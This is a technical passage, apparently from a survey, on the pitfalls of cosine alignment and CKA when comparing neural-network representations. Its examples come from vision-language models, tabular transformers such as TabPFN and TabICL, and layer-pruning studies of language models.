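Most current evidence comes from vision-language models. These turn an image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, usually one for each small patch, and feed them to a language model alongside the text. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that some visual tokens are attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention but carry little information. In models built on Llama-2-7B, a token counted as one kind of sink if coordinate 1415 or 2533 was more than 20 times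 the root-mean-square size of the token's coordinates.

The effect of such a coordinate on the cosine depends on the vector's width. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one that is 20 times the root-mean-square size accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the squared length. One that is 50 times that size accounts for 61%. Two tokens that share only this coordinate would have cosines of 0.10 and 0.61, respectively.

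A vector can be long without having a rogue dimension. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) checked nine vision-language models whose visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times longer than their text tokens. They took the longest visual token in each model and plotted the sizes of its coordinates. The values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the extra length came from all the coordinates together. Because they checked only one token per model, the result is weak evidence about ordinary tokens.

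In November 2026 they reported a related problem in three other models. A few text vectors, called hubs, were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removed the hubs. Subtracting the mean removes an offset and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks large coordinates, so we can't tell from this fix whether an offset or a few large coordinates had caused the problem.

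### The cosine of two averages

Some studies average the vectors in each space and then compute a single cosine between the averages. The result can differ greatly from the mean of the per-sample cosines.

Suppose both spaces share a component of length 1, and each sample also has a component of length 3 that is unrelated between the spaces. If the components are at right angles, the typical per-sample cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over $n$ samples cancels most of the unrelated part, and the cosine between the averages is about

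$$\frac{1}{1 + 9/n}$$

The value is 0.92 for 100 samples, 0.991 for 1,000 and 0.9991 for 10,000. A value above 0.999 may therefore show only that the two datasets have similar means.

Per-sample cosines can also be high when the average representations point in opposite directions. For example, each sample's representation may combine a component of length 3 that averages to zero across samples with an orthogonal component of length 1 that all samples share. If the first component is identical in both spaces and the second is reversed, every per-sample cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while the cosine between the averages is −1.

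*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows how much information averaging can discard. One of the models studied, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. It uses 50 tokens to represent a short sequence of actions. The researchers passed its activations through a sparse autoencoder and put the reconstruction back into the model. When they averaged over the 50 tokens, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. The average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

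Training the autoencoder to give neighbouring moments similar codes raised the cosine between adjacent codes from 0.86 to 0.997. But the codes again lost useful detail, and performance worsened in every model.

### What absolute values hide

Balef and colleagues average the absolute value of the cosine, so a reversed vector counts as a perfect match. This is reasonable when the sign is arbitrary, as with principal components. But the sign of a trained network's activations matters, because the next layer produces different outputs for $x$ and $-x$.

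The four points from the first section show what can go wrong. They lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Change | Mean cosine | Mean absolute cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse all four points | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the first two only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn all four by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a set of four points, the third is the negative of the first and the fourth is the negative of the second. Negating all four preserves their arrangement, and a new decoder can undo the change. Negating only the first two moves the first point onto the third and the second onto the fourth, so no decoder can tell the members of each pair apart. The mean absolute cosine between original and changed points is 1 in both cases, but CKA differs between them, as does the share of samples with a negative cosine.

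The Fubini–Study distance gives a precise way to separate a sign flip from a real change of direction. For real vectors it is the angle between the lines on which they lie:

$$d_{\mathrm{FS}}(x,y) = \arccos\frac{|x\cdot y|}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The distance ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. Cosines of 0.9 and −0.9 both give 26 degrees, while the ordinary angles are 26 and 154 degrees. A study of drift between checkpoints can report this distance together with the share of negative cosines. If the distance is near zero but many cosines are negative, many vectors have reversed direction but otherwise barely turned. The distance alone would hide these reversals, just as the absolute cosine does.

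Taking absolute values also raises the score expected by chance. The plain cosine between random vectors averages zero, but its absolute value averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ in $D$ dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.012, so a small absolute cosine has to be compared with that value, not zero.

### What each correction removes

Centring, standardising and shuffling the pairs detect different problems, as three constructed cases with 768 coordinates show. In the first two, one coordinate is very large and the other 767 are random values of 1 or −1, unrelated between the two spaces. In the third, every entry is 1 or −1, and 40% of the samples have the same vector in both spaces, while the rest have unrelated vectors.

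| Source of the high cosine | Raw | Centred | Standardised | Raw, pairs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is always 100 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| One coordinate is 100 or −100, and matches between spaces | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40% of samples have one fixed vector | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Centring removes the constant coordinate but not the one that varies. The varying coordinate also passes the shuffle test, because the two spaces agree on it. The score is misleading because it seems to describe the whole vector, when a single coordinate out of 768 produces it. Standardising reveals this by giving every coordinate the same variance.

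The third case resembles the visual tokens in Fan and colleagues' study. They classed about 40% of the tokens as sinks or "dead" tokens, whose vectors barely depend on the image. For one type of sink, the average vectors from 1,000 images had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Centring and standardising do not help here, because subtracting the same vector from identical vectors leaves them identical. An ordinary shuffle helps only partly, since it mixes sinks with other tokens. The better test shuffles images but still pairs each token with one of the same type. In the constructed case, this shuffle gives 0.40, the same as the raw score.

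Each correction can also remove real signal. If fine-tuning shifts every vector in the same direction, centring hides the shift, even though it may affect the model's output head. Subtracting a matched baseline removes whatever the baseline contains. In the sycophancy study, the neutral activation was closest to the conflict-avoiding persona 84.7% of the time at layer 18, so the subtraction may have removed part of the sycophantic behaviour.

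Standardising discards the relative sizes of the coordinates, so a coordinate that is mostly noise counts as much as one that the next layer uses heavily. The result also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating both spaces together can change the standardised cosine but not the plain cosine.

Shuffling leaves the vectors alone but does not say how to interpret a small difference from the real score. For a shared offset there is a simple answer. Suppose the offset is the same in both spaces, the deviations from it have equal length, and they are at right angles to it. Then

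$$\text{centred cosine} = \frac{\text{raw} - \text{shuffled}}{1 - \text{shuffled}}$$

If the raw score is 0.99 and the shuffled score is 0.98, the centred cosine is 0.5. Rounding both scores to two decimal places makes that result quite uncertain, so papers with scores this close to 1 need to report more digits.

Another useful control is to compare each vector with a specific wrong partner. Grant and colleagues did this when they injected activations recorded during one robot task into a model performing another. They checked whether the resulting movement had a higher cosine with the first task's movement or the second's, and treated differences of 0.05 or less as ties. In π0.5, 0.3% of the steps were ties, but in another model, X-VLA, 60% were. For most of X-VLA's steps, a high cosine with one task's movement would not have shown which task the robot was following.

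### Visual tokens compared with input words

Choosing a reference is especially difficult for visual tokens. A connector, usually a small network, converts an image encoder's output into vectors with the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings, which represent words before the first layer. Since the model accepts both, comparing visual tokens with word embeddings seems natural.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 images to compare visual tokens with word embeddings in three models from the LLaVA family, which pairs an image encoder with an existing language model. In a sample of 10,000 visual tokens from each model, the mean absolute cosine was between about 0.06 and 0.08, so by this measure the tokens look almost orthogonal to the word embeddings.

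This average similarity is low, but still five to seven times the level for random directions at these models' widths. A difference between the average visual token and the average word could account for the excess, so the excess is not evidence of shared content. The average also covers words in general, and a token for a dog should not resemble most of the vocabulary, so the average is a poor guide to its similarity to "dog".

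In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA model built on Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, and looked for the vocabulary entry closest to each image patch. For most patches, the highest cosine was only about 0.1. The closest entries were often fragments of computer code such as "_status".

Here the chance level matters even more, because searching a large vocabulary raises the best score. The highest cosine between a random vector and $M$ random directions is roughly

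$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{D}}$$

The search found a highest cosine of about 0.1, which is no more than one would expect from random directions with about 152,000 vocabulary entries and 2,048 dimensions.

The ranking of a visual token's nearest words can be informative even when the cosines are only slightly above chance. With OLMo-7B as the language model, Krojer and colleagues found cosines of roughly 0.07 to 0.15 between visual tokens and their nearest words. For OLMo's width and vocabulary, random directions would give a best cosine of about 0.07. Yet 40% to 60% of the visual tokens had words related to the image among their nearest neighbours.

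### Visual tokens compared with words in context

A word's vector takes in information from the surrounding text as it passes through a language model. Word embeddings contain none of that context, while a visual token has already passed through a whole image encoder. Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens method therefore compares visual tokens with the vectors of words in context.

The researchers ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through each language model and saved the vectors of individual words at eight layers, keeping up to 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. For each visual token, the method finds the five saved vectors, from any layer, that have the highest cosine with it. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words related to the marked patch or to the rest of the image. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 84.4% of the 1,020 examples they had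 also labelled.

They trained nine models by combining three language models with three image encoders. Only the connector was trained, so the language model could not adapt to the images. They also tested six existing models. The averages over all 15 models and all layers were:

| Reference for the visual tokens | Tokens with a related word in the top five |
|---|---|
| Input word embeddings | 32% |
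| Output matrix, as in the logit lens | 24% |
| Words in context, from several layers | 68% |

The logit lens scores low partly because it uses the output matrix, which predicts the next word, and that word need not describe the current patch. For an image that contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned possible continuations. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, did no better on average. In the model that combined OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 34.3% with the logit lens to 25.2% with the tuned lens.

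A larger pool of references also makes a good match more likely by chance, but that does not explain most of the difference. In three of the trained models, 58.4% of tokens were still interpretable with only 0.1% of the saved vectors, compared with 71.6% with all of them. A connector early in its training is a better baseline. With the same references and judge, 11.7% of tokens were interpretable after 100 steps and 75.1% after 6,000.

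In early layers, visual tokens most resembled word representations from the language model's middle layers. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, visual tokens entering the first layer had most of their nearest neighbours in layer 8. Comparing them only with text from the same layer would have missed many of these matches. In the six existing models, early visual tokens also matched text from later layers, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the best match was as early as layer 4.

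With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, visual tokens from every depth matched layer 16 best, but the choice of layer may be an artefact. Hubs in layer 16 would produce the same result, and so would a general direction that the visual tokens shared with that layer. Repeating the layer search with standardised vectors, and with neighbours from mismatched images as a baseline, would help to rule out these explanations.

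### High cosine between layers of long vectors

Visual tokens also change direction more slowly than text tokens. In the nine trained models, the cosine between a visual token and its own input often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in PaliGemma-3B, a Google vision-language model. The cosine between consecutive layers stayed high for visual tokens over the first ten layers, then declined to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15.

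Vector length explains at least part of this. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream. If a vector has length 10 and the layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles, the cosine between the vectors before and after the update is 0.71. For a vector of length 100, the same update gives 0.995. A high cosine between layers therefore means that the update was small relative to the vector or mostly parallel to it. The layer may still have computed something useful.

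Fan and colleagues tested the effect of vector length by multiplying the visual tokens by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The tokens then changed direction between layers much as text tokens do, but the model performed worse at image understanding. Cosine alignment would score the original and scaled tokens as identical at the input, although the model processes them differently.

Shanbhag and colleagues inferred from a patching test that the visual content hardly changes. They copied visual activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the output distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same test on text. But the model has only 18 layers, so information from visual tokens has little chance to affect the answer after layer 15. When they copied the activations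 into middle layers, where more of the network could still use them, the divergence rose to 0.89.

### Whether the mismatch hampers the model

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the poor match with input words makes it harder for a model to recall facts about the subject of an image. Language models look up many facts in their early layers, at the tokens that name the subject. If a vision-language model recognises the subject only in later layers, that is too late for the early layers to retrieve those facts.

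Researchers gave 14 models an image and a factual question about its subject, then asked the same question in text with the subject's name. Questions counted only if the model could identify the subject from the image. Eleven models did worse with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had far more training on images, answered 53% correctly, compared with 49% for its original language model.

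For three LLaVA models, the researchers then took the early-layer outputs that the original language model computed from the subject's name and copied them into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

The experiment supports the claim that information arrives too late, but not the claim that a low cosine is the cause. The copied outputs may contain facts about the subject, so they could supply the answer as well as correct the alignment. The cosine measurements cover only three models, all of which performed poorly. Linking low cosine to poor performance would require the same measurements for Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3, which had little or no loss.

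Kim and colleagues also see the mismatch as a problem and conclude that the language model must translate visual tokens into a form it can use. Fan and colleagues argue almost the opposite about the early layers, that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer text and can skip the first few. Both groups trained altered models to test their explanations.

| Alteration | Benchmark score before | After | Source |
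|---|---|---|---|
| No attention updates to visual tokens, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.3 on vision-centred tasks | 24.9 | Kim and colleagues |
| No attention updates to visual tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 on vision-centred tasks | 40.8 | Kim and colleagues |
| No attention updates to visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 on average | 48.3 | Fan and colleagues |
| Visual tokens enter at layer 5, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 on average | 53.3 | Fan and colleagues |
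| Visual tokens enter at layer 10, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 on average | 51.3 | Fan and colleagues |

The two groups' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. Both found that attention between visual tokens helps, especially on tasks that depend on position or fine detail. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that little of this useful processing happens in the first four or five layers. Their benchmarks cover general questions, reading text, locating objects and avoiding false descriptions, but none isolates the recall of facts about a recognised subject, where Venhoff and colleagues found the loss. Skipping early layers could therefore be harmless on most image tasks and still prevent a model from using facts stored in those layers.

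A better match with language does not guarantee better performance either. In the LatentLens study, models using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, had about as many interpretable tokens as models using other encoders, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others. Krojer and colleagues did not establish whether the words their method finds affect the model's answers.

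### A constant gap between images and text

Image vectors and caption vectors may lie in different parts of the space even when the two sets have the same internal arrangement. In 2022, Liang and colleagues introduced the term "modality gap" for this separation in models trained to match images with captions.

Let $m_v$ be the average image vector and $m_t$ the average text vector. Suppose that each image and its caption depart from their own averages by the same vector $d_i$, of length $d$ and at right angles to both averages. Their cosine is

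$$\cos(x_i,y_i) = \frac{m_v\cdot m_t + d^2}{\sqrt{\|m_v\|^2+d^2}\,\sqrt{\|m_t\|^2+d^2}}$$

If the averages $m_v$ and $m_t$ are at right angles and each has length 3, and $d$ is 1, the cosine is 0.10. CKA subtracts $m_v$ from the images and $m_t$ from the captions, which leaves $d_i$ in both spaces and gives a score of 1. A gap that is the same for every pair does not affect CKA, whatever its size. If the gap varies from pair to pair, part of it remains after centring and can lower the score.

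A decoder trained on text embeddings may fail on image embeddings, because the gap between the two shifts every input away from the vectors it was trained on. CKA does not detect this shift. Centring the image and text embeddings separately before taking the cosine would reveal both the gap and how well the embeddings match once it is removed.

Images and text must also be in separate matrices for CKA to ignore the gap. If a researcher compares two layers and puts visual and text tokens in the same matrix, centring subtracts one overall average and leaves the two groups apart. Suppose half the variance separates the groups and the other half is spread evenly over 100 dimensions within them. Two layers that agree only on which tokens came from an image would then have a CKA of

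$$\frac{1}{1+1/100} = 0.99$$

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) avoids this by computing CKA separately for visual and text tokens. In models that feed visual tokens in with the text, both kinds changed smoothly from layer to layer. In a separate plot of the vectors, reduced to three dimensions, images and text formed distinct groups in the middle layers, and these groups merged by the end of the network.

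CKA computed within each group cannot detect that merger if the groups only move closer together. The plot shows the merger, but only in three dimensions and without a score. Dividing the distance between the two group averages at each layer by the typical spread within a group would measure it directly.

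## Comparing layers within one trained network

To see how a network transforms its inputs, a researcher can save every layer's output in a single run and score every pair of layers. Papers often show each measure's scores as a square grid, and some combine both measures in one grid, with CKA above the diagonal and cosine alignment below it. Bright squares along the diagonal mark groups of consecutive layers that resemble one another. To interpret these squares, we need to know how similar two layers would be if nothing of interest happened between them.

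### How residual connections raise both scores

Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, so its output still contains its input. A simple model shows how much similarity this creates. Start with centred random vectors of length 1, and let every layer add a random update of length $r$ that is unrelated to everything already in the stream. With many dimensions, and many more samples than dimensions, the scores between the stream after $j$ layers and after $k$ layers (with $j<k$) are approximately

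$$\text{mean cosine} = \sqrt{\frac{1+jr^2}{1+kr^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1+jr^2}{1+kr^2}$$

For updates of length 0.3, this gives:

| Layers compared | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Even residual layers that compute nothing useful score high with their neighbours on both cosine alignment and CKA, and the scores fall with distance. Late layers also look more alike than early ones, because the residual stream grows with depth while the updates do not. Residual connections therefore produce a smooth decline away from the diagonal of the similarity matrix by default, so a sharp boundary between two groups of layers is more informative.

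Experiments on residual convolutional networks (ResNets) are consistent with this. Kornblith and colleagues compared a ResNet's activations after each residual addition separately from those inside the blocks. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) did the same for ResNet-50 and found high CKA between neighbouring layers after the additions, while layers inside the blocks mostly did not resemble other layers. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) tested the effect of residual connections by removing them from one of the three stages of a ResNet-56 whose neurons communicate in pulses. The layers in that stage then differed markedly from those in the stage before but still resembled one another, so residual connections are not the only source of high similarity.

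Residual connections may also keep the coordinates stable. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, centred the vectors and compared each layer with the last layer. The mean cosine followed the same trend as CKA. A rotation would lower the cosine but leave CKA unchanged, so they concluded that little or no rotation occurs between the layers. In multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) without residual connections, they found that CKA could be high without a high cosine.

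The conclusion is safer for neighbouring layers than for distant ones. Jiang and colleagues report that vectors from layers far apart were almost at right angles. Later updates could have outweighed the original vectors, or the layers could have gradually rotated them. Two curves with the same trend can't distinguish these explanations, but fitting a rotation between an early layer and the last one would.

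The training data also affected the map. On CIFAR-10, the later layers formed a plateau of high similarity, but on the larger ImageNet dataset, the cosine fell quickly on both sides of the diagonal. The architecture was the same, so residual connections alone cannot explain the plateau.

### Blocks of similar layers in six tabular models

Balef and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of both scores, studying six transformers for tabular data: three versions of TabPFN (v1, v2 and 2.5), TabICL, LimiX-2M and LimiX-16M. Given a table in which only some rows have labels, each model predicts the missing labels in one pass, without any change to its weights. The part of each model that makes the predictions has 12 or 24 layers.

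One study of tabular models computed linear CKA and the mean absolute cosine between the outputs of every pair of layers, averaged over 49 binary classification tasks. Adjacent layers were generally similar. In every model except TabPFN v1 and TabICL, the layers also formed clear blocks, and representations changed little within a block and more at its edges. Separate tests on multiclass and regression tasks also showed blocks.

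Small samples could have inflated these CKA values. Of the 49 tasks, 34 come from PMLBmini, a collection of datasets with 32 to 500 rows. If each row counts as one sample, the smallest dataset has only 32 samples, and ordinary CKA between two sets of random noise with 32 samples and 512 neurons is about 0.94. But the other 15 tasks, from the TabArena benchmark, have 748 to 10,000 rows, and the two collections produced largely the same patterns. So the blocks are probably real, although some of the values may be too high.

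In some places, cosine was high but CKA was low. Balef and colleagues suggest that this may be because certain attention heads stretch some dimensions of the embedding, but they did not test this explanation against others. It fits the earlier example, in which stretching one of 100 features left the cosine at 0.77 and CKA at 0.20.

Small samples cannot be the cause here, because they raise CKA. Changes in the lengths of individual vectors are also an unlikely cause in TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5 and LimiX-2M, which normalise every token's vector to the same length at the end of each block. A shared offset remains a plausible cause, because the cosine formula used here does not subtract the mean.

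A stretch would leave the layer's information intact, but an offset could hide a loss of information. Recomputing the cosines on centred vectors would distinguish the two cases. Comparing the principal components of the two layers would provide a further check, because a stretch along those components changes their variances but keeps the same patterns over the samples.

### Decoders trained for each layer

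The similarity maps show where representations change, but not at which layer the answer can be decoded. To test this, Balef and colleagues applied two kinds of decoder after each layer. One was the model's original decoder, unchanged, as in the logit lens. The other was a separate decoder for each layer, with the same architecture as the original. They froze the rest of the model and trained the separate decoders on synthetic tables, so these decoders could not succeed by memorising the labels of the test datasets.

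The trained decoders performed well from early layers in all six models. The original decoder needed more depth, and its performance often jumped suddenly. Balef and colleagues divide the process into four overlapping stages, which are clearer in some models than in others:

| Stage | Trained decoders | Original decoder | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mapping | Poor | Poor | The first layers finish encoding the input |
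| Feature engineering and labelling | Improve rapidly | Usually lags behind | Features and labels take shape |
| Prediction ensembling | Already level | Still improving | Representations move towards the form the decoder reads |
| Prediction calibration | Good | Ranks rows well, then improves its yes-or-no decisions | The model adjusts its confidence |

The third stage, which appears distinctly only in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-2.5, is the clearest case of information that is present but in a form the original decoder cannot yet fully use. The trained decoders have stopped improving, so later layers add little that such a decoder can use. The original decoder keeps improving because the layers are changing how they represent the answer.

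Neither similarity score could have shown this by itself. If an early layer has low similarity to the last layer on both measures, the model may not have computed the answer yet, or it may have stored the answer in another form. The original decoder would fail in both cases, and only the trained decoder distinguishes them. High scores would also be inconclusive, as the earlier example of a deleted feature showed.

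A smaller mismatch of the same kind appears in the calibration stage. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive rows above negative ones, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold used to separate them. From the middle layers to the final ones, the original decoder matched the trained decoders on ROC-AUC but had much lower balanced accuracy. If a layer adds the same amount to every row's score, for example, the ranking doesn't change, but every row can end up on the same side of the threshold. A shift shared by all the representations could cause this, and such shifts don't affect CKA.

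A good result from a trained decoder also has limits. These decoders are small neural networks with a hidden layer, so they can extract information that a linear readout cannot. As with any probe, the rest of the network may not use that information.

In another test, Balef and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on one layer and applied it unchanged to the others. Probes trained on early layers worked better on later layers than probes trained on later layers did on early ones. They conclude that layers preserve earlier features and add new ones. CKA and cosine alignment cannot reveal this asymmetry, since both give the same value whichever layer comes first. The asymmetry could also arise because the classes move further apart with depth, which may make later layers easier for any probe that uses roughly the right direction.

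High similarity between a layer's input and output doesn't necessarily make the layer unnecessary, because later layers can depend on the small difference. Skipping an early layer harmed performance the most, while skipping a middle or late layer often had little or no effect. This was because performance, as measured with the trained decoders, often fell immediately after the missing layer and recovered a few layers later. But the models were generally sensitive to swapping layers, more so than language models.

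### TabPFN-3: a stable middle and a late reorganisation

Gong and colleagues asked what later layers contribute if early ones already support good predictions. The main model they studied, TabPFN-3, has 24 layers of width 512, numbered 0 to 23. They analysed its representations of the unlabelled rows in 272 classification datasets.

Both scores showed the same overall pattern. Representations moved steadily away from their starting point in the early layers. The middle layers formed a block in which even distant layers were highly similar, and the final layers diverged from that block. The number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance rose early, stayed high through the middle and fell sharply at the end.

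To compare these changes with what a decoder could extract, they trained probes on each layer for 72 of the datasets. The table shows the average change over each range of layers.

| Layers | Principal components needed | Linear probe accuracy | Small neural network probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | +11.0 | +2.7 points | +2.8 points |
| 9 to 17 | +1.0 | +0.9 points | +1.5 points |
| 17 to 23 | −10.6 | −0.4 points | +0.5 points |

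The amount of geometric change was a poor guide to the change in decodable information. Probe accuracy kept rising through the middle layers, where both similarity scores were high. In the last layers, the scores fell and the representation lost about ten of its main dimensions, but probe accuracy rose by only half a point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The late reorganisation may still help the model's own decoder, which predicts by comparing each unlabelled row with the labelled ones. On the 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues measured the cosine between each row's vector and the average vector of every class. The gap between the highest and second-highest cosine grew from 0.13 at layer 17 to 0.25 at layer 23. Datasets whose representations lost more dimensions at the end of the network tended to have larger increases in this gap (correlation 0.51), though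 this does not show that one change caused the other.

The same 72 datasets allow a direct comparison between the original decoder and a linear readout fitted separately to each layer:

| Readout | Accuracy at layer 2 | Accuracy at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own decoder | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Readout fitted to the layer | 82.2% | 85.6% |

At layer 2, the fitted readout is 1.8 points better than the original decoder, so the decoder misses some information that is already there. At layer 23, the fitted readout is 1.8 points worse. Each fitted readout is trained on only half of a dataset's unlabelled rows (whose true labels the researchers know), while the original decoder was trained extensively and can use the labelled rows directly. The fitted readout's score therefore does not set an upper limit on the information a layer contains.

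Its accuracy still rises by 3.4 points between the two layers, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.8. A mismatch with the original decoder cannot explain that rise, because each layer has its own readout. The experiment does not show whether the later layers bring in new information by attending to the labelled rows again or make existing information easier for a linear readout to use.

Gong and colleagues also report that class information is strongly decodable by layer 2, but they used a different test for this. They trained linear probes on each layer's attention output before it is added to the residual stream. Accuracy on the 105 multiclass datasets rose from 46.0% at layer 0 to 71.8% at layer 2, then fell to 60.0% at layer 23. The fall does not mean that the model loses class information, because the residual stream can retain what earlier layers added.

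A representation can also change a great deal after the prediction has settled. For 72.2% of the rows, the original decoder's prediction reached its final class by layer 9 and stayed there. Gong and colleagues examined such rows in the 60 datasets where they were most common, and found that about 69% of the total movement between layers occurred after layer 9, measured in the ten or fewer directions with the most variance. Low similarity between layer 9 and the final layer would therefore be weak evidence about whether the prediction had settled by layer 9.

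The benefit of depth also varied between rows. Rows close to examples of another class gained more accuracy between layers 9 and 23 than clearly separated rows did. A similarity score averaged over the dataset combines both groups.

Two studies qualify the idea that later layers are redundant. Gong and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 performed worse on average when they replaced its full sequence of layers with repeats of one pretrained layer, and also when they changed the order of the layers. Balef and colleagues trained a small model that applies a single layer six times, and it performed almost as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters. The results are compatible because only the model from Balef and colleagues was trained to reuse the same layer.

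### The opposite disagreement in TabICL

Gong and colleagues also drew similarity maps for four related models. The maps for TabPFN-v2 and TabPFN-2.5 again showed blocks, most visibly in CKA. TabICL and its successor TabICLv2 had high CKA across much of their depth, while cosine similarity fell more strongly between distant layers. Balef and colleagues found the reverse in places, with high cosine similarity and low CKA.

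The paper concludes that the vectors change direction while the arrangement of the rows stays similar. But it computes cosine similarity on uncentred vectors, so part of the gap between cosine and CKA could come from an offset instead of a rotation.

The later layers still contributed despite high CKA. A small neural network probe was 2.9 percentage points more accurate on the last third of TabICL's layers than on the first third, and the gain was 2.0 points for TabICLv2.

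### Three similarity maps of a language model

In the tabular studies, each sample is a row. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens of a single prompt as the samples, then combines results from many prompts. Its CKA scores therefore measure how similarly two layers arrange the tokens of a prompt.

They add a third measure, which builds a tree for each layer by linking every token after the first to the earlier token with the closest vector. Two layers are similar if their trees share many links. This amounts to nearest-neighbour overlap with one neighbour per token, restricted to earlier tokens, so it captures local arrangement.

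The three measures gave different maps of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open language models. The tree links formed distinct groups of layers along the diagonal. In one multiple-choice question, Llama's last group began at layer 18, where the logit lens also first returned answer letters. In Qwen, the last group began at layer 21 and the letters appeared at layer 22. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that a change in local arrangement can accompany a change in what the output head can decode.

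Sakajo and colleagues then used each measure to score how much every layer changed its input, and removed the roughly 10% of layers that changed it least. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned versions of both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems that require several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Measure | Layers removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
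| Llama 3.1 8B | None | none | 68.4% | 70.4% |
| | Cosine | 24, 25, 26, 27 | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| | CKA | 24, 25, 26, 31 | 66.9% | 5.8% |
| | Shared tree links | 23, 24, 25, 26 | 67.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | none | 74.3% | 80.4% |
| | Cosine | 15, 16, 17 | 56.1% | 35.9% |
| | CKA | 4, 25, 27 | 70.0% | 26.3% |
| | Shared tree links | 14, 15, 16 | 53.4% | 31.1% |

No measure was consistently best for choosing which layers to remove. For Llama, the choices based on cosine and CKA differed by a single layer. Removing layer 31 instead of layer 27 barely changed accuracy on MMLU but reduced it on GSM8K from 43.0% to 5.8%. For Qwen, removing the layers chosen with CKA gave by far the best results on MMLU and the worst on GSM8K.

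One possible explanation is that layers near the end convert the stream into the form that the output head reads. If a layer does this mainly by rotating or shifting the vectors, its output would have a high CKA with its input, so a CKA-based method would rate it as safe to remove. Removing it might do little damage when the model only has to choose among four letters, but severe damage when it has to write out a solution. Sakajo and colleagues did not test this explanation, which could be done by training a new output head for the shortened model.

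### A stable space with an unstable direction

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for a single feature within the larger space: valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. They studied the open language models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories about 171 emotions. For each emotion and layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of nine stories and removed the main directions found in neutral texts. This gave one vector per emotion.

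One study used CKA to compare the full set of 171 emotion vectors between layers. It tracked valence by finding the direction in each layer that best matched human ratings of pleasantness, usually the first principal component, and taking the cosine between the directions from different layers. This cosine compares two axes, whereas per-sample alignment would compare the two layers' vectors for each emotion.

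In Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between every pair of layers. The first principal component's correlation with valence reached 0.83 in the early layers but fell sharply around layer 18. In Apertus, by contrast, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21. CKA showed a reorganisation over roughly the same layers, with values as low as 0.33 in one set of stories.

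van der Ben and colleagues conclude that Gemma preserves valence information even where the correlation collapses, because the space as a whole remains similar. A CKA of 0.73 does not guarantee that, because the score can stay high after a single feature disappears. With 171 emotions and far wider layers, the small sample could also have raised the score.

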